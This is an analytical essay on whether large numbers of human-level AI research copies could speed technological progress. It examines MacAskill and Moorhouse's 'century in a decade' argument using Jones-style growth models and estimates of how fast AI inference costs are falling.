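# Why more AI research labour could speed up technology even if AI never becomes smarter than humans

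## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

Most long-run economic growth has come from better technology, which comes largely from research. Until now people have done nearly all of that research, so it could grow only as fast as societies trained and paid more researchers. Artificial intelligence may remove this limit. A trained AI system is software, and anyone with enough computers can run more copies of it. If one copy could do the work of a human researcher, the supply of research labour would grow as fast as computing capacity, rather than as fast as education and population allow.

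The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have worked out the consequences in most detail, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They conclude that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Much of the paper concerns AI far more able than any person, but its central calculation does not require such AI. The result comes from the large number of AI researchers, even if each is no better than a good human one.

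### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Human research effort grows slowly, by at most about 4% a year.
2. The amount of research work that AI systems can do grows many times faster, and it goes on doing so up to and beyond the point where it equals the work of all human researchers.
3. AI does reach that point, called parity.
4. From about then on, the world's total research effort grows at close to the AI rate.
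5. When research effort grows much faster, technology improves faster, even after allowing for duplicated work and for problems that get harder.

It follows that technological progress speeds up sharply after parity, whether or not AI ever surpasses human researchers.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that human research effort grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, which MacAskill and Moorhouse round down to 4%. Even that pace will be hard to keep up, because the share of people who do research cannot keep rising for ever and world population grows by only about 1% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research labour is growing about 25-fold a year on current trends, which they describe as 600 times faster than the human rate (an increase of 2,400% against one of 4%). The gap is smaller, though still very large, when measured by doubling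 time, since human effort doubles in about eighteen years and AI labour in under three months.

The claim about the total follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose humans and AI have reached parity, each supplying 100 units of research effort. A year later, at those growth rates, humans supply 104 units and AI 2,500, so the total has risen thirteenfold. If AI labour grew only fivefold, the total would still triple. Growth in the total would also give little warning of this jump. Two years before parity, at the 25-fold rate, AI supplies less than 0.2% of what humans supply. Total effort grows by about 8% in the next year, doubles in the year after that, and rises thirteenfold in the year after parity.

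*Research effort*, written S in the economic models, is the total input of research work from humans and AI together. Its unit is the *researcher-equivalent*, the amount of AI work that contributes as much as one additional human researcher would. *AI research labour* is the part of research effort that AI systems supply. The *technology level*, written A, is the stock of useful knowledge to which research adds. Economists can't count knowledge directly, so they usually measure it by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If the same workers with the same machines produce 1% more than last year, TFP has risen by 1%. Doubling research effort at best makes the technology level rise twice as fast; it does not double the level itself.

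A running copy of an AI can count for less than one researcher-equivalent, as when the millionth copy mostly repeats what other copies have done. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that AI research labour grows in line with the number of AI researchers, which they consider reasonable but open to disagreement.

### What parity means

AI reaches parity when it contributes as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. The world has roughly ten million researchers, so the simplest picture of parity is ten million AI systems, each as capable as an average researcher who works remotely. If there were 100,000 such systems at the start and their number grew 25-fold a year, they would reach ten million in about seventeen months.

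Parity should be measured by AI's contribution to research as a whole, not by the human hours it saves. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows why. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold produced in one year. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 150 million researcher-years, or fifteen times what all the world's researchers work in a year. But world science did not become sixteen times as productive, because no one would have paid for most of those hours and biologists still had the rest of their work to do.

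MacAskill and Moorhouse also use the word for the stage at which AI systems can collectively do almost all the cognitive work of research. One sense can apply without the other, and I think it matters a lot which one a reader has in mind.

An AI that did half the tasks of research very well but couldn't do the other half might add as much as doubling the number of human researchers. Further copies would add little, because humans would still have to do the other half. For total research effort to keep growing as fast as AI research effort after AI's contribution matches that of humans, AI has to be able to do nearly all the tasks.

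### What "not smarter than humans" allows

The baseline calculation holds the ability of each AI fixed. It assumes that developers use every improvement in training to run equally able AI with less computing power, and that they use all new computing power to run more copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect this. They think it fairly likely that AI will surpass even the best human researchers, and they think the baseline is probably an underestimate. Because the baseline does not depend on superhuman AI, readers who doubt that such AI is possible, or near, would need a different reason to reject it.

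The assumption is that each AI system can do a researcher's job, which includes picking a question worth asking, planning the work, keeping at it for weeks and noticing when a result is wrong. It does not require an AI to have ideas that a good researcher could not have had. High scores on science exams do not show that an AI can do the whole job. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this for machine-learning research, where people choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish. Because the comparison is with a remote researcher, the AI does not have to do physical lab work, but someone or something else must.

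A research director who wanted more results could hire more people, get the same people to work faster, or hire better people. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the extreme version of each, as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it. It does best on work that divides into parallel parts. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot.

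The argument from quantity depends only on having more workers. Faster workers would also help where each step of a project depends on the one before, at least as long as thinking takes up most of the time. The argument leaves out any gain from more capable workers, which may be significant. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player alive, played a game against "the world": four world-class players suggested moves, and tens of thousands of participants analysed the options and voted. Kasparov won. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the game to show how much extra ability might be worth on top of numbers. It is an equally good warning that numbers may not make up for a lack of extra ability, although a single game of chess, played one move at a time, gives a crowd far less work to divide up than science does.

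### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse state their conclusion as "a century in a decade". "A century" means the progress that a hundred years would bring if the number of researchers kept growing at its past average rate. They associate this with total factor productivity (TFP) growth of 1.25% a year, which would multiply TFP by about 3.5 over a hundred years. To fit the same rise into ten years, TFP would have to grow by about 13% a year.

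To convey what this would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. They worry that people and institutions would not speed up along with the technology, so governments would have a tenth of the time to make the same decisions.

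Their list of the past century's advances does not quite match their measure of progress. The list includes quantum theory, penicillin and the spread of universal human rights, while TFP captures only what changes measured output. They also expect progress to be uneven, with mathematics, computer science and computational biology advancing fastest, and fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, gaining less. A decade could therefore contain a century of progress on average and still look quite different from the twentieth century sped up tenfold.

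### Where the idea comes from

The best-known precursor of the argument depends on machines being smarter than humans. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky later took up Good's passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a study of what happens when a mind uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. A machine only as good as its designers would not start an intelligence explosion by the route Good described.

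The economist Robin Hanson started instead from the idea of copying minds. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he asked what would happen if engineers learned to run models of particular human brains on computers before anyone built human-level AI. These "uploads", which he later called ems, would think like the people they came from but could be copied quickly and cheaply. He told Gizmodo that one could train a single em to be a good lawyer and then make a billion copies. According to an article in Angle Journal (2015), the em population could grow as fast as factories could make the hardware to run it.

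Hanson's early growth model, however, attributed faster growth to cheap machine workers across the economy, not to more researchers making discoveries sooner. Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, reported that growth rates could easily rise tenfold or more once machines substituted for human labour. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which sets out the analysis, uses an exogenous growth model, meaning one that takes the pace of technological progress as given.

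In *The Duplicator* (2021), Holden Karnofsky asked how the economy would change if a machine could instantly copy people, as one does in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. His answer rests on a loop in which more people have more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output supports more people. He argues that this loop once made growth accelerate, but broke when richer societies began to have fewer children. Copying people would restore it, even if the copies were no better than the originals. For example, several copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could each pursue an experiment or a field that the original has no time for.

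In Karnofsky's worked example, 100 people produce 100 units of resources, every 10 units are enough to create one more duplicate, and new ideas raise productivity by 5% in the first year. Growth starts slowly but eventually produces numbers too large for his spreadsheet. When he lets the population grow only exponentially, the spreadsheet can handle about a thousand years of growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't need Karnofsky's loop, because they can base the growth of AI labour on existing trends in computing. A software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software, would add to that growth. Karnofsky also says that more people bring faster progress only if their number grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, and this condition applies to both versions of the argument.

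Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, popularised this picture in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) with the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He described millions of copies of one AI system, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote in a follow-up essay that such systems might arrive within one to two years. He is forecasting the effects of AI workers that are faster and smarter than humans as well as numerous, so his forecasts don't automatically apply to AI of ordinary ability. He expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, partly because he thinks a tiny number of researchers, often the same people repeatedly, make the major discoveries. That pattern is evidence for the value of skill, and it supports the argument from quantity only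 if the AI being copied is as good as those few people.

Current views on the argument fall into several camps. MacAskill, Moorhouse and Karnofsky hold that once AI can do research, having enough AI researchers would speed up technology even if none were smarter than a human. Writers who follow Good, including Yudkowsky, emphasise machines that improve their own intelligence. Hanson focuses on cheap copied labour throughout the economy. Another camp believes that progress is limited by real-world data and social obstacles, so even smarter-than-human AI would add very little. Amodei finds this implausible, though he accepts that these limits would be strong at first. Others doubt that AI will be able to do a researcher's whole job soon, or ever, in which case the number of copies anyone can run hardly matters.

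## How does growth in research effort turn into faster progress?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue from more research effort to "a century in a decade" using a rule for how much faster technology improves when more researchers work on it. Charles Jones introduced the rule in growth economics in the 1990s. It allows for wasted effort and for problems that get harder, and it still gives a very large speed-up.

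### The production function

Growth economists treat new technology as something researchers produce from their own effort and existing knowledge. Unlike most products, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. Someone has to write a novel or design a car only once, however many copies are sold (Jones, 1998, *Growth*). Everyone's productivity therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not the stock per person.

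The formula for how that stock grows goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. MacAskill and Moorhouse write it as:

growth rate of A = α S^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the technology level and S is research effort. The constant α only scales the formula to fit the pace of progress in some starting year. The two exponents determine how the pace of progress depends on A and S.

The duplication parameter, λ, is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research effort at a given moment rises by 1%. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 1.68, and multiplying it by a hundred speeds up progress about thirtyfold. Economists call this shortfall "stepping on toes". Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints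 could delay a technological singularity*, explains it by comparing research with manufacturing. A firm that doubles all its inputs can at least make and sell twice as much of the same product, but when two research teams do the same work, they produce the same blueprint, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

The difficulty parameter, β, is the percentage by which the growth rate falls when the technology level rises by 1% and research effort stays the same. Growth slows because researchers find the easy ideas first, an effect called "fishing out". Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives an example from AI, where developers improved their models by removing duplicated text from the training data, a gain they can make only once. MacAskill and Moorhouse set β at 2.4. At that value, each time the technology level doubles, the world needs about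 nine times as much research effort to keep the same growth rate.

β is a net figure, because old discoveries also help researchers to make new ones. If β were 0, the help would be strong enough for a fixed number of researchers to raise technology by the same percentage every year for ever. Between 0 and 1, researchers with more knowledge behind them add more to the stock each year, but a smaller percentage of it. Above 1, they add less even in absolute terms. Both of the values that MacAskill and Moorhouse use come from Bloom and colleagues, who assumed the 0.75 and then estimated the 2.4 from the history of the whole economy between 1930 and 2015.

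### The steady rate

Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate, g_S, and call the growth rate of technology g_A. Each year the growth in effort pushes g_A up by λ times g_S, in percentage terms, while the increasing difficulty of research pulls it down by β times g_A. The two cancel when λg_S equals βg_A, which gives the steady rate:

g_A = λ g_S / β

With effort growing by 4% a year, this comes to 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. The 1.25% in the definition of a century's progress comes from this calculation.

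In this result, the long-run pace of progress depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. A world with ten times as many researchers would have better technology, but if their number also grew by 4% a year, its technology would still improve by 1.25% a year in the long run. To sustain progress at ten times the usual pace, research effort has to keep growing ten times as fast, at 40% a year.

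When the growth rate of research effort changes, technology growth takes time to settle at its new steady rate, and it settles sooner the faster effort grows. If effort grows by 4% a year, half of any small gap between technology's growth rate and its steady rate closes in about 23 years, compared with about seven months if effort grows fivefold each year. A steady-state formula usually describes the very long run, but because fast-growing effort shortens the adjustment, the formula can also be useful for a single decade of AI-driven research.

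The baseline assumes that the economy has been in its steady state, which may be wrong. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) argues that the United States has been far from its steady state because education levels and the share of people in research have been rising. If both stopped rising and research effort grew only as fast as world population, the same formula would give technology growth of 0.3% a year. A hundred years of growth at 1.25% a year may therefore be more progress than humans would make on their own in the next hundred years, which makes "a century in a decade" a demanding standard.

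### Progress as accumulated effort

The steady rate leaves out what happens on the way there. For that one needs the full solution, which takes two steps. Multiply both sides of the production function by βA^β. The left side becomes the rate at which A^β changes, and on the right A drops out, leaving βαS^λ. Adding this up from the starting date onwards gives:

A^β = A₀^β + βα ∫ S^λ dt

A₀ is the starting technology level, and the integral is the total research effort since then, discounted for duplication. Tadepalli uses the same solution for progress in AI software.

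We can measure this accumulated effort in "present years", where one present year is the work that today's number of researchers does in a year. At 1.25% growth, a century of progress takes 636 present years of effort. Human researchers would supply that in a hundred years because their number keeps growing. Each further century of progress takes about twenty times as much effort as the one before, so the second takes about 12,800 present years and the third about 257,000.

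Given these figures, the argument's conclusion can hold even if difficulty rises steeply. A twentyfold increase in difficulty is an enormous obstacle for a workforce that doubles every eighteen years, but it delays one that grows fivefold every year by about two and a half years. The figures are also why astronomical amounts of AI labour do not bring astronomical progress.

### The crossover

Suppose humans supply 1 unit of research effort, growing by 4% a year, and AI supplies 0.001 units, growing 25-fold a year. The last column of the table gives the growth rate of technology at that moment, assuming λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4.

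| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Rise in total over the year | Technology growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 1.00 | – | 1.25% |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.025 | 1.07 | 6% | 1.27% |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.625 | 1.71 | 60% | 1.75% |
| 3 | 1.12 | 15.6 | 16.7 | almost tenfold | 8.8% |
| 4 | 1.17 | 391 | 392 | 23-fold | about 50% |

The totals follow the same arithmetic as the earlier parity example and also assume that AI can do the whole of a researcher's job. The last column shows that technology responds later than effort does. At the end of the second year, AI supplies more than a third of all research effort, yet technology is growing by only 1.75% a year, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year. After three years, total effort has risen nearly seventeenfold, but the technology level is only about 7% higher than at the start, compared with 4% without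 AI. Productivity statistics would show very little sign of a speed-up until it was well under way.

The 50% figure in the last row comes from the formula, and nobody has observed anything close to it. It assumes that researchers can turn extra thinking into results without waiting for experiments or equipment, and that λ stays at 0.75 even when effort is hundreds of times larger than any level at which economists have observed λ.

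### A jump compared with a trend

In Jones's model, a sudden, one-time increase in the number of researchers, such as from ten million to a hundred million, affects growth only temporarily. People often picture automated research as an increase of this kind.

Suppose research effort jumps tenfold and then goes back to growing by 4% a year. After the discount for duplication, the jump makes progress 5.6 times as fast, so technology growth rises from 1.25% to about 7% a year. But the extra researchers also use up the easier ideas faster. Growth falls to 3.2% after ten years, 2.3% after twenty, and 1.5% after fifty. The first decade brings about 36 years' worth of progress at the old rate. In the very long run, technology is about 58 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but improves no faster than it did before the jump.

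Progress would slow once the research workforce stopped growing, however large it had become. If research effort grew fivefold every year for ten years, technology would be improving by about 50% a year at the end. If effort then stayed at that level, ten million times today's, the rate of improvement would fall below 4% a year within another ten years. The argument from quantity therefore depends on AI labour continuing to multiply after parity, for as long as the fast progress is supposed to last.

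*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) considers an economy in which machines do all the research but people are still needed to produce everything else. Eventually, the stock of machines can grow only as fast as output, and output only as fast as technology and the human workforce allow. Research effort then grows at g_A plus the growth rate of the population. With λ/β at about a third, the steady-rate formula shows long-run technology growth rising from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. Before this limit applies, there can be a period of very rapid growth, because computing equipment is still a small part of the economy and investors could expand it many times over. That period could easily be long enough for a decade of extraordinary progress.

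### Romer's model

The contrast between a jump and a trend depends on β being greater than 0. In the economist Paul Romer's model of 1990, which Jones set out to correct, it is 0 and λ is 1. The growth rate of technology is then simply proportional to the number of researchers:

growth rate of A = α S

If this were right, AI labour would hardly need to grow for the argument to hold. Ten times as many researchers would permanently raise technology growth from 1.25% to 12.5% a year, so each decade would bring a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. If research effort grew fivefold a year, technology would be growing by almost 4,000% a year after five years.

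The historical record is strong evidence against Romer's formula. Research effort grew by about 4% a year from 1930 to 2015, or roughly thirtyfold in total. The formula implies that the rate of technology growth should also have risen thirtyfold, but it didn't rise. This mismatch led Jones to add the term for difficulty. Evidence from before the twentieth century doesn't favour either model, since the economist Michael Kremer found that the record of population growth back to one million BC is consistent with both.

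MacAskill and Moorhouse chose the model that is less favourable to their argument of the two. It fits the fact that the world has employed many more researchers without getting faster progress, and the calculation below starts from that fact.

### What a century in a decade requires

MacAskill and Moorhouse first estimate how much research effort would have to grow to produce a century of progress in ten years. Effort would have to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, for technology to start improving ten times as fast. It would then have to grow by 40% a year to keep up that pace as research gets harder, which they count as a factor of 29 over ten years. Multiplying the two factors gives an increase of about 620-fold, which they state as "600 or more".

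However, the steady-rate formula uses rates that compound continuously, and 40% growth compounded continuously for ten years is a factor of 55, which makes the rise nearly 1,200-fold. The correction matters little in practice, because a real increase would be spread over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by calculating numerically the constant rate at which effort would have to grow, and they find that it would have to roughly double every year.

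We can check this with the exact solution. The table shows how much progress different paths of total effort would produce in ten years, starting from the present human level and growth rate of 1.25%.

| Path of research effort | Total rise over ten years | Years' worth of progress | Technology growth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 4% a year | 1.5-fold | 10 | 1.25% |
| Jumps tenfold, then grows 4% a year | 15-fold | 36 | 3.2% |
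| Doubles every year | 1,000-fold | 81 | 20% |
| Grows 2.2-fold every year | 2,700-fold | 100 | 24% |
| Grows fivefold every year | 10 million-fold | 279 | 50% |
| Grows 25-fold every year | 100 trillion-fold | 658 | 101% |

If research effort starts at today's level and doubles every year, a decade brings somewhat less than a century's worth of progress. If the decade instead starts at parity, when AI has already doubled total effort, ten further doublings bring 97 years' worth. Growth of "around 100% a year" is therefore about enough to produce a century of progress in the decade after parity, but a little too low for a decade that starts from today's level of effort.

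MacAskill and Moorhouse's second result is for a scenario they call conservative, in which AI reaches parity when training runs can't get any larger, no software feedback loop occurs, and the remaining sources of growth slow by about 30%. Effort would then grow fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. They find that this would multiply the technology level by around 50, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

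The exact solution gives lower figures than those published. If total effort starts at the present human level, technology improves 33-fold, or 279 years' worth of progress. If it starts at twice that level, as it would at parity, technology improves 41-fold, or about 297 years' worth. The published figures are probably higher because they were calculated in yearly steps, with the effort reached at the end of each year applied to the whole year. That method gives a 49-fold improvement, or 311 years' worth, which is very close to the published figures. It gives more than the exact solution because effort grows substantially within each year in this scenario.

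The conclusion still holds by a wide margin at these parameter values. If effort grows fivefold a year, the first century of progress takes five and a half years, and each later century takes another two and a half. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that growth less than half as fast as in their conservative scenario would still bring a century of progress in a decade. If "half" means half as many doublings, effort would grow by a factor of 2.24 a year. That is just above the 2.2 required when starting from the present human level, but it leaves some room if the decade starts at parity.

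The effort is also concentrated late in the decade. With fivefold growth, about 70% of it comes in the final year, after allowing for duplication. If the trend ended a year early, the decade would still contain far more than a century of progress, but whether AI brings 100 years of progress or 300 depends on whether the growth lasts. The bottom row of the table calls for more caution than the others. It has ten million times the effort of the row above but less than two and a half times the progress, and it comes from applying a formula fitted to a few decades of modest growth to a workforce unlike any that has existed.

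### When extra researchers add less and less

The production function assumes that λ stays the same at every scale, so a tenfold increase in researchers speeds progress up by a factor of 5.6 whether it starts from ten million or ten trillion. A constant λ seems doubtful, because research managers would presumably first hand out the work that is easiest to divide. Later researchers would get tasks that are harder to do in parallel, until almost all the remaining work consisted of steps that each needed the result of the one before.

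Trammell suggested a harsher formula to MacAskill and Moorhouse, who report it in a footnote. It makes the growth rate of technology proportional to the logarithm of research effort:

growth rate of A = θ ln(S)

θ is a constant, and the units of S are such that, at today's level, 1% more effort still speeds progress up by 0.75%. The formulas therefore agree about small changes and part company over large ones. With technology growth at 1.5% today, the figure used in the footnote, every tenfold rise in effort adds 2.6 percentage points to growth. Under the original formula every tenfold rise multiplies it by 5.6, before any increase in difficulty.

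A ten million-fold rise is seven tenfold rises, so it raises technology growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. This is above the target of 15%, which is ten times the original rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the margin is small enough that the case is no longer clear, especially since this version of the formula leaves out the rising difficulty of research.

That comparison overstates the progress, because technology growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold a year, technology growth rises linearly from 1.5% to 19.6% and averages 10.6% over the ten years, which produces about 70 years' worth of progress. A full century's worth would require effort to grow elevenfold a year. At the current trend of 25-fold growth a year, the decade would contain about 130 years' worth, so the conclusion holds even on this formula if AI labour grows quickly enough.

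Adding difficulty back into the formula lowers the result further. With β at 2.4 and today's growth at 1.25%, fivefold growth in effort would bring about 38 years of progress in ten years. That figure is rough, because Bloom and colleagues estimated 2.4 with the original formula and would have found a different value with this one.

However, the logarithmic formula does not fit history unless something is added to it. If research effort shrinks by 4% for each year we go back, the formula implies that technology growth was zero about 33 years ago. It is more useful as a stress test for very large amounts of research effort than as an alternative account of past research.

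In a rival account, *Growth Without Scale Effects* (Young, 1995) proposes that a larger economy develops a greater variety of products, such as more kinds of contraceptive, and that each needs its own research to keep improving. Adding researchers then increases the number of products but not the number of researchers working on each, so growth does not speed up. On this view, research has spread across more products over the past century, and ideas have not necessarily become harder to find.

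Jones objects that these models depend on the coincidence that the number of products grows exactly in proportion to the population. If it grows more slowly, a larger population makes growth accelerate again, as in Romer's model. If it grows faster, long-run growth again depends on population growth, as in Jones's own model. In the essay *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell objects that almost all of these models imply that a society could produce unlimited output almost instantly by concentrating its research on fewer and fewer products, which is hard to believe. Only Young's original version avoids this, because in it extra researchers working on the same product soon achieve very little. Trammell's best guess is that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the fall in what each researcher achieves.

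In an extreme version described by Trammell and Korinek, more research effort raises the growth rate towards a maximum that no number of researchers can exceed. They add that this is hard to rule out from the historical record, because economists can estimate the ratio of λ to β much better than either one separately. Steady progress despite growing effort could mean that both are high or that both are low.

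The value of λ matters a great deal over a single decade, even though the long-run rate of progress depends only on the ratio. With fivefold growth in effort and the ratio held at its usual value, ten years bring 218 years of progress if λ is 0.5, 86 if it is 0.25, and 24 if it is 0.1. When λ is low, progress takes much longer to approach the long-run rate. For fivefold growth to bring a century of progress in a decade, λ has to be a little above 0.25.

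In Trammell's 2026 article, the ceiling on useful research effort can itself move. With today's tools, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test possible improvements, usually several times over. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them run many of those tests at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", a term that also covers software for coordinating teams of AI agents. How much research effort is useful at any moment then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing up their work.

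He thinks researchers have usually been the scarcer of the two in the past, which would explain why the standard formula has worked well enough. AI could reverse this by increasing the number of researchers much faster than anyone improves the tools for coordinating them. It could also raise the ceiling sharply at first, since copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge and share their code and experimental records without years of training. If the tools then improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the standard results hold. If they improve more slowly, progress still speeds up, but by less than you would expect from the number of AI researchers, and adding more of them does nothing until the tools catch up.

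## How fast is the supply of AI research labour growing?

MacAskill and Moorhouse reach their 25-fold figure by multiplying two trends. The cost of running AI at a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year. Inference compute, the computing power used to run trained AI systems, grows about 2.5-fold a year. In their baseline, both gains go into running more copies of AI systems.

### Where the two numbers come from

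The evidence for the tenfold fall is mainly one price comparison. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from GPT-3.5. By early 2025 a cloud company was charging about $0.04 for a million tokens from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that scored higher than GPT-3.5 on a broad test of knowledge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* spreads this 500-fold fall over "less than 3 years" to get tenfold a year. The interval was about two and a quarter years, so the price fell roughly fifteenfold a year.

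The results of such comparisons depend heavily on the models and tests chosen. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI and computing, made similar comparisons on six benchmarks and found that prices fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year. Tenfold was therefore a cautious reading of the price data available at the time.

The 2.5-fold figure comes from the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips, which had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. MacAskill and Moorhouse round this up because the total excludes other chips, such as Google's. They assume that companies will keep dividing their chips between training and running AI in about the same proportion. As a cross-check, they note that AI companies' revenue was growing two- to threefold a year and that a dollar bought about 1.35 times as much computing power as the year before. Doubling revenue each year therefore implies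 about 2.7 times as much computing power each year.

Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and the use of tools, add a further threefold gain each year. Including this gain would raise the yearly growth estimate from 25-fold to 75-fold. But market prices already reflect those improvements, since the cheap models on sale benefit from them too, so multiplying a price-based estimate by three would count them twice.

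### What "600 times faster" compares

The figure of 600 is a ratio of yearly percentage increases, and it depends heavily on the period chosen. With the same underlying trends, AI labour grows by 31% and human effort by 0.33% over one month, a ratio of 94. Over two years, they grow by 62,400% and 8.2%, a ratio of more than 7,600.

Logarithmic growth rates avoid this problem, and the growth model also uses them. The natural logarithm of 25 is 3.22 and that of 1.04 is 0.039, so AI labour grows about 82 times as fast as human effort, whatever the unit of time. Comparing doubling times gives the same ratio.

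MacAskill and Moorhouse write that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research effort would still grow far more rapidly than before. This is true if we divide the yearly percentage by 100, because AI labour would then grow by 24% a year. But if we divide the logarithmic rate by 100, so that each doubling takes a hundred times as long, AI labour grows by only 3.3% a year, which is slower than human research effort has grown.

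### Counting cheaper hardware twice

The price of a given level of performance can fall because better software does the same work with less computation, because chips deliver more computation per dollar, or because sellers accept thinner margins. Only better software lets a company run more copies on the computing power it already has. Cheaper chips also let the world run more copies, but the 2.5-fold growth in inference compute already includes that gain. The revenue cross-check explicitly includes it by multiplying revenue by the 1.35-fold yearly gain in computing power per dollar. Dividing the tenfold price fall by 1.35 to avoid counting the gain twice leaves 7.4, and multiplying by 2.5 gives growth of about 18-fold a year instead of 25-fold.

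The effect of thinner profit margins on prices is harder to remove, because companies rarely publish what it costs them to serve a model. Some also sell at a loss, funded by investors, which lowers prices without making the AI more efficient.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second argument for the tenfold figure that does not depend on prices. Effective training compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) grows more than tenfold a year. They say that doubling it very roughly halves the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance. However, their footnote to that sentence supports a much weaker relationship.

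The cost of running a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, the values that training sets. The cost of training it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that developers get the most from a training budget when they increase parameters and text in equal proportion. A model with half the parameters needs half the text, so it costs half as much to run but only a quarter as much to train. Running efficiency therefore rises with the square root of training efficiency, so a tenfold gain in training efficiency makes AI only about 3.2 times cheaper to run.

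The square-root relationship does not always hold. The same footnote cites experiments on a simple board game, in which ten times as much training replaced about fifteen times as much computation during play. Developers can also train a small model for longer than Hoffmann's rule recommends, using more computation once in training to use less each time the model runs. But another study the paper cites puts the saving from each such trade at about a factor of ten in total. Such a saving can raise growth for a year or two but cannot be repeated every year.

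Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used prices to reach almost the same number as the square-root rule. They found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they looked at openly available models, which many companies compete to host, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left an efficiency gain of about 3.2-fold a year. With inference compute growing 2.5-fold a year, AI labour would grow about eightfold a year.

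Lowering the estimate from 25-fold to eightfold growth a year cuts the logarithmic growth rate by about a third. If eightfold growth continued for ten years from the present level of research effort, the standard formula would give around 390 years of progress, compared with 658 at the 25-fold rate. A century of progress in a decade would need only 2.2-fold growth a year. The correction makes more difference to the timing of parity, since a population of 100,000 AI researchers would take about 27 months, instead of 17, to reach ten million.

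### Prices and chips in 2026

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), written with Luke Emberson for Epoch AI, provides much stronger evidence for the price trend. Roodman and Emberson tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, the price of a fixed score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

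*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics problems, but only 7- to 10-fold a year on games.

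The price of a given performance level also falls more slowly as time passes. When a score is first reached, its price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins and would not let anyone run more copies.

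This slowdown matters for the argument from quantity because its baseline holds each AI's ability fixed. Once AI can do a researcher's job, the same slowdown applies to that level of performance, so the later rate is the relevant one for most of the following decade. That rate also includes cheaper chips. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI figure that chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. Dividing the later rate of 4.7 by 1.49 gives an efficiency gain of about 3.2-fold a year, the same as the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues. The agreement is partly luck, since Epoch AI did not measure margins or track any performance level over a whole decade.

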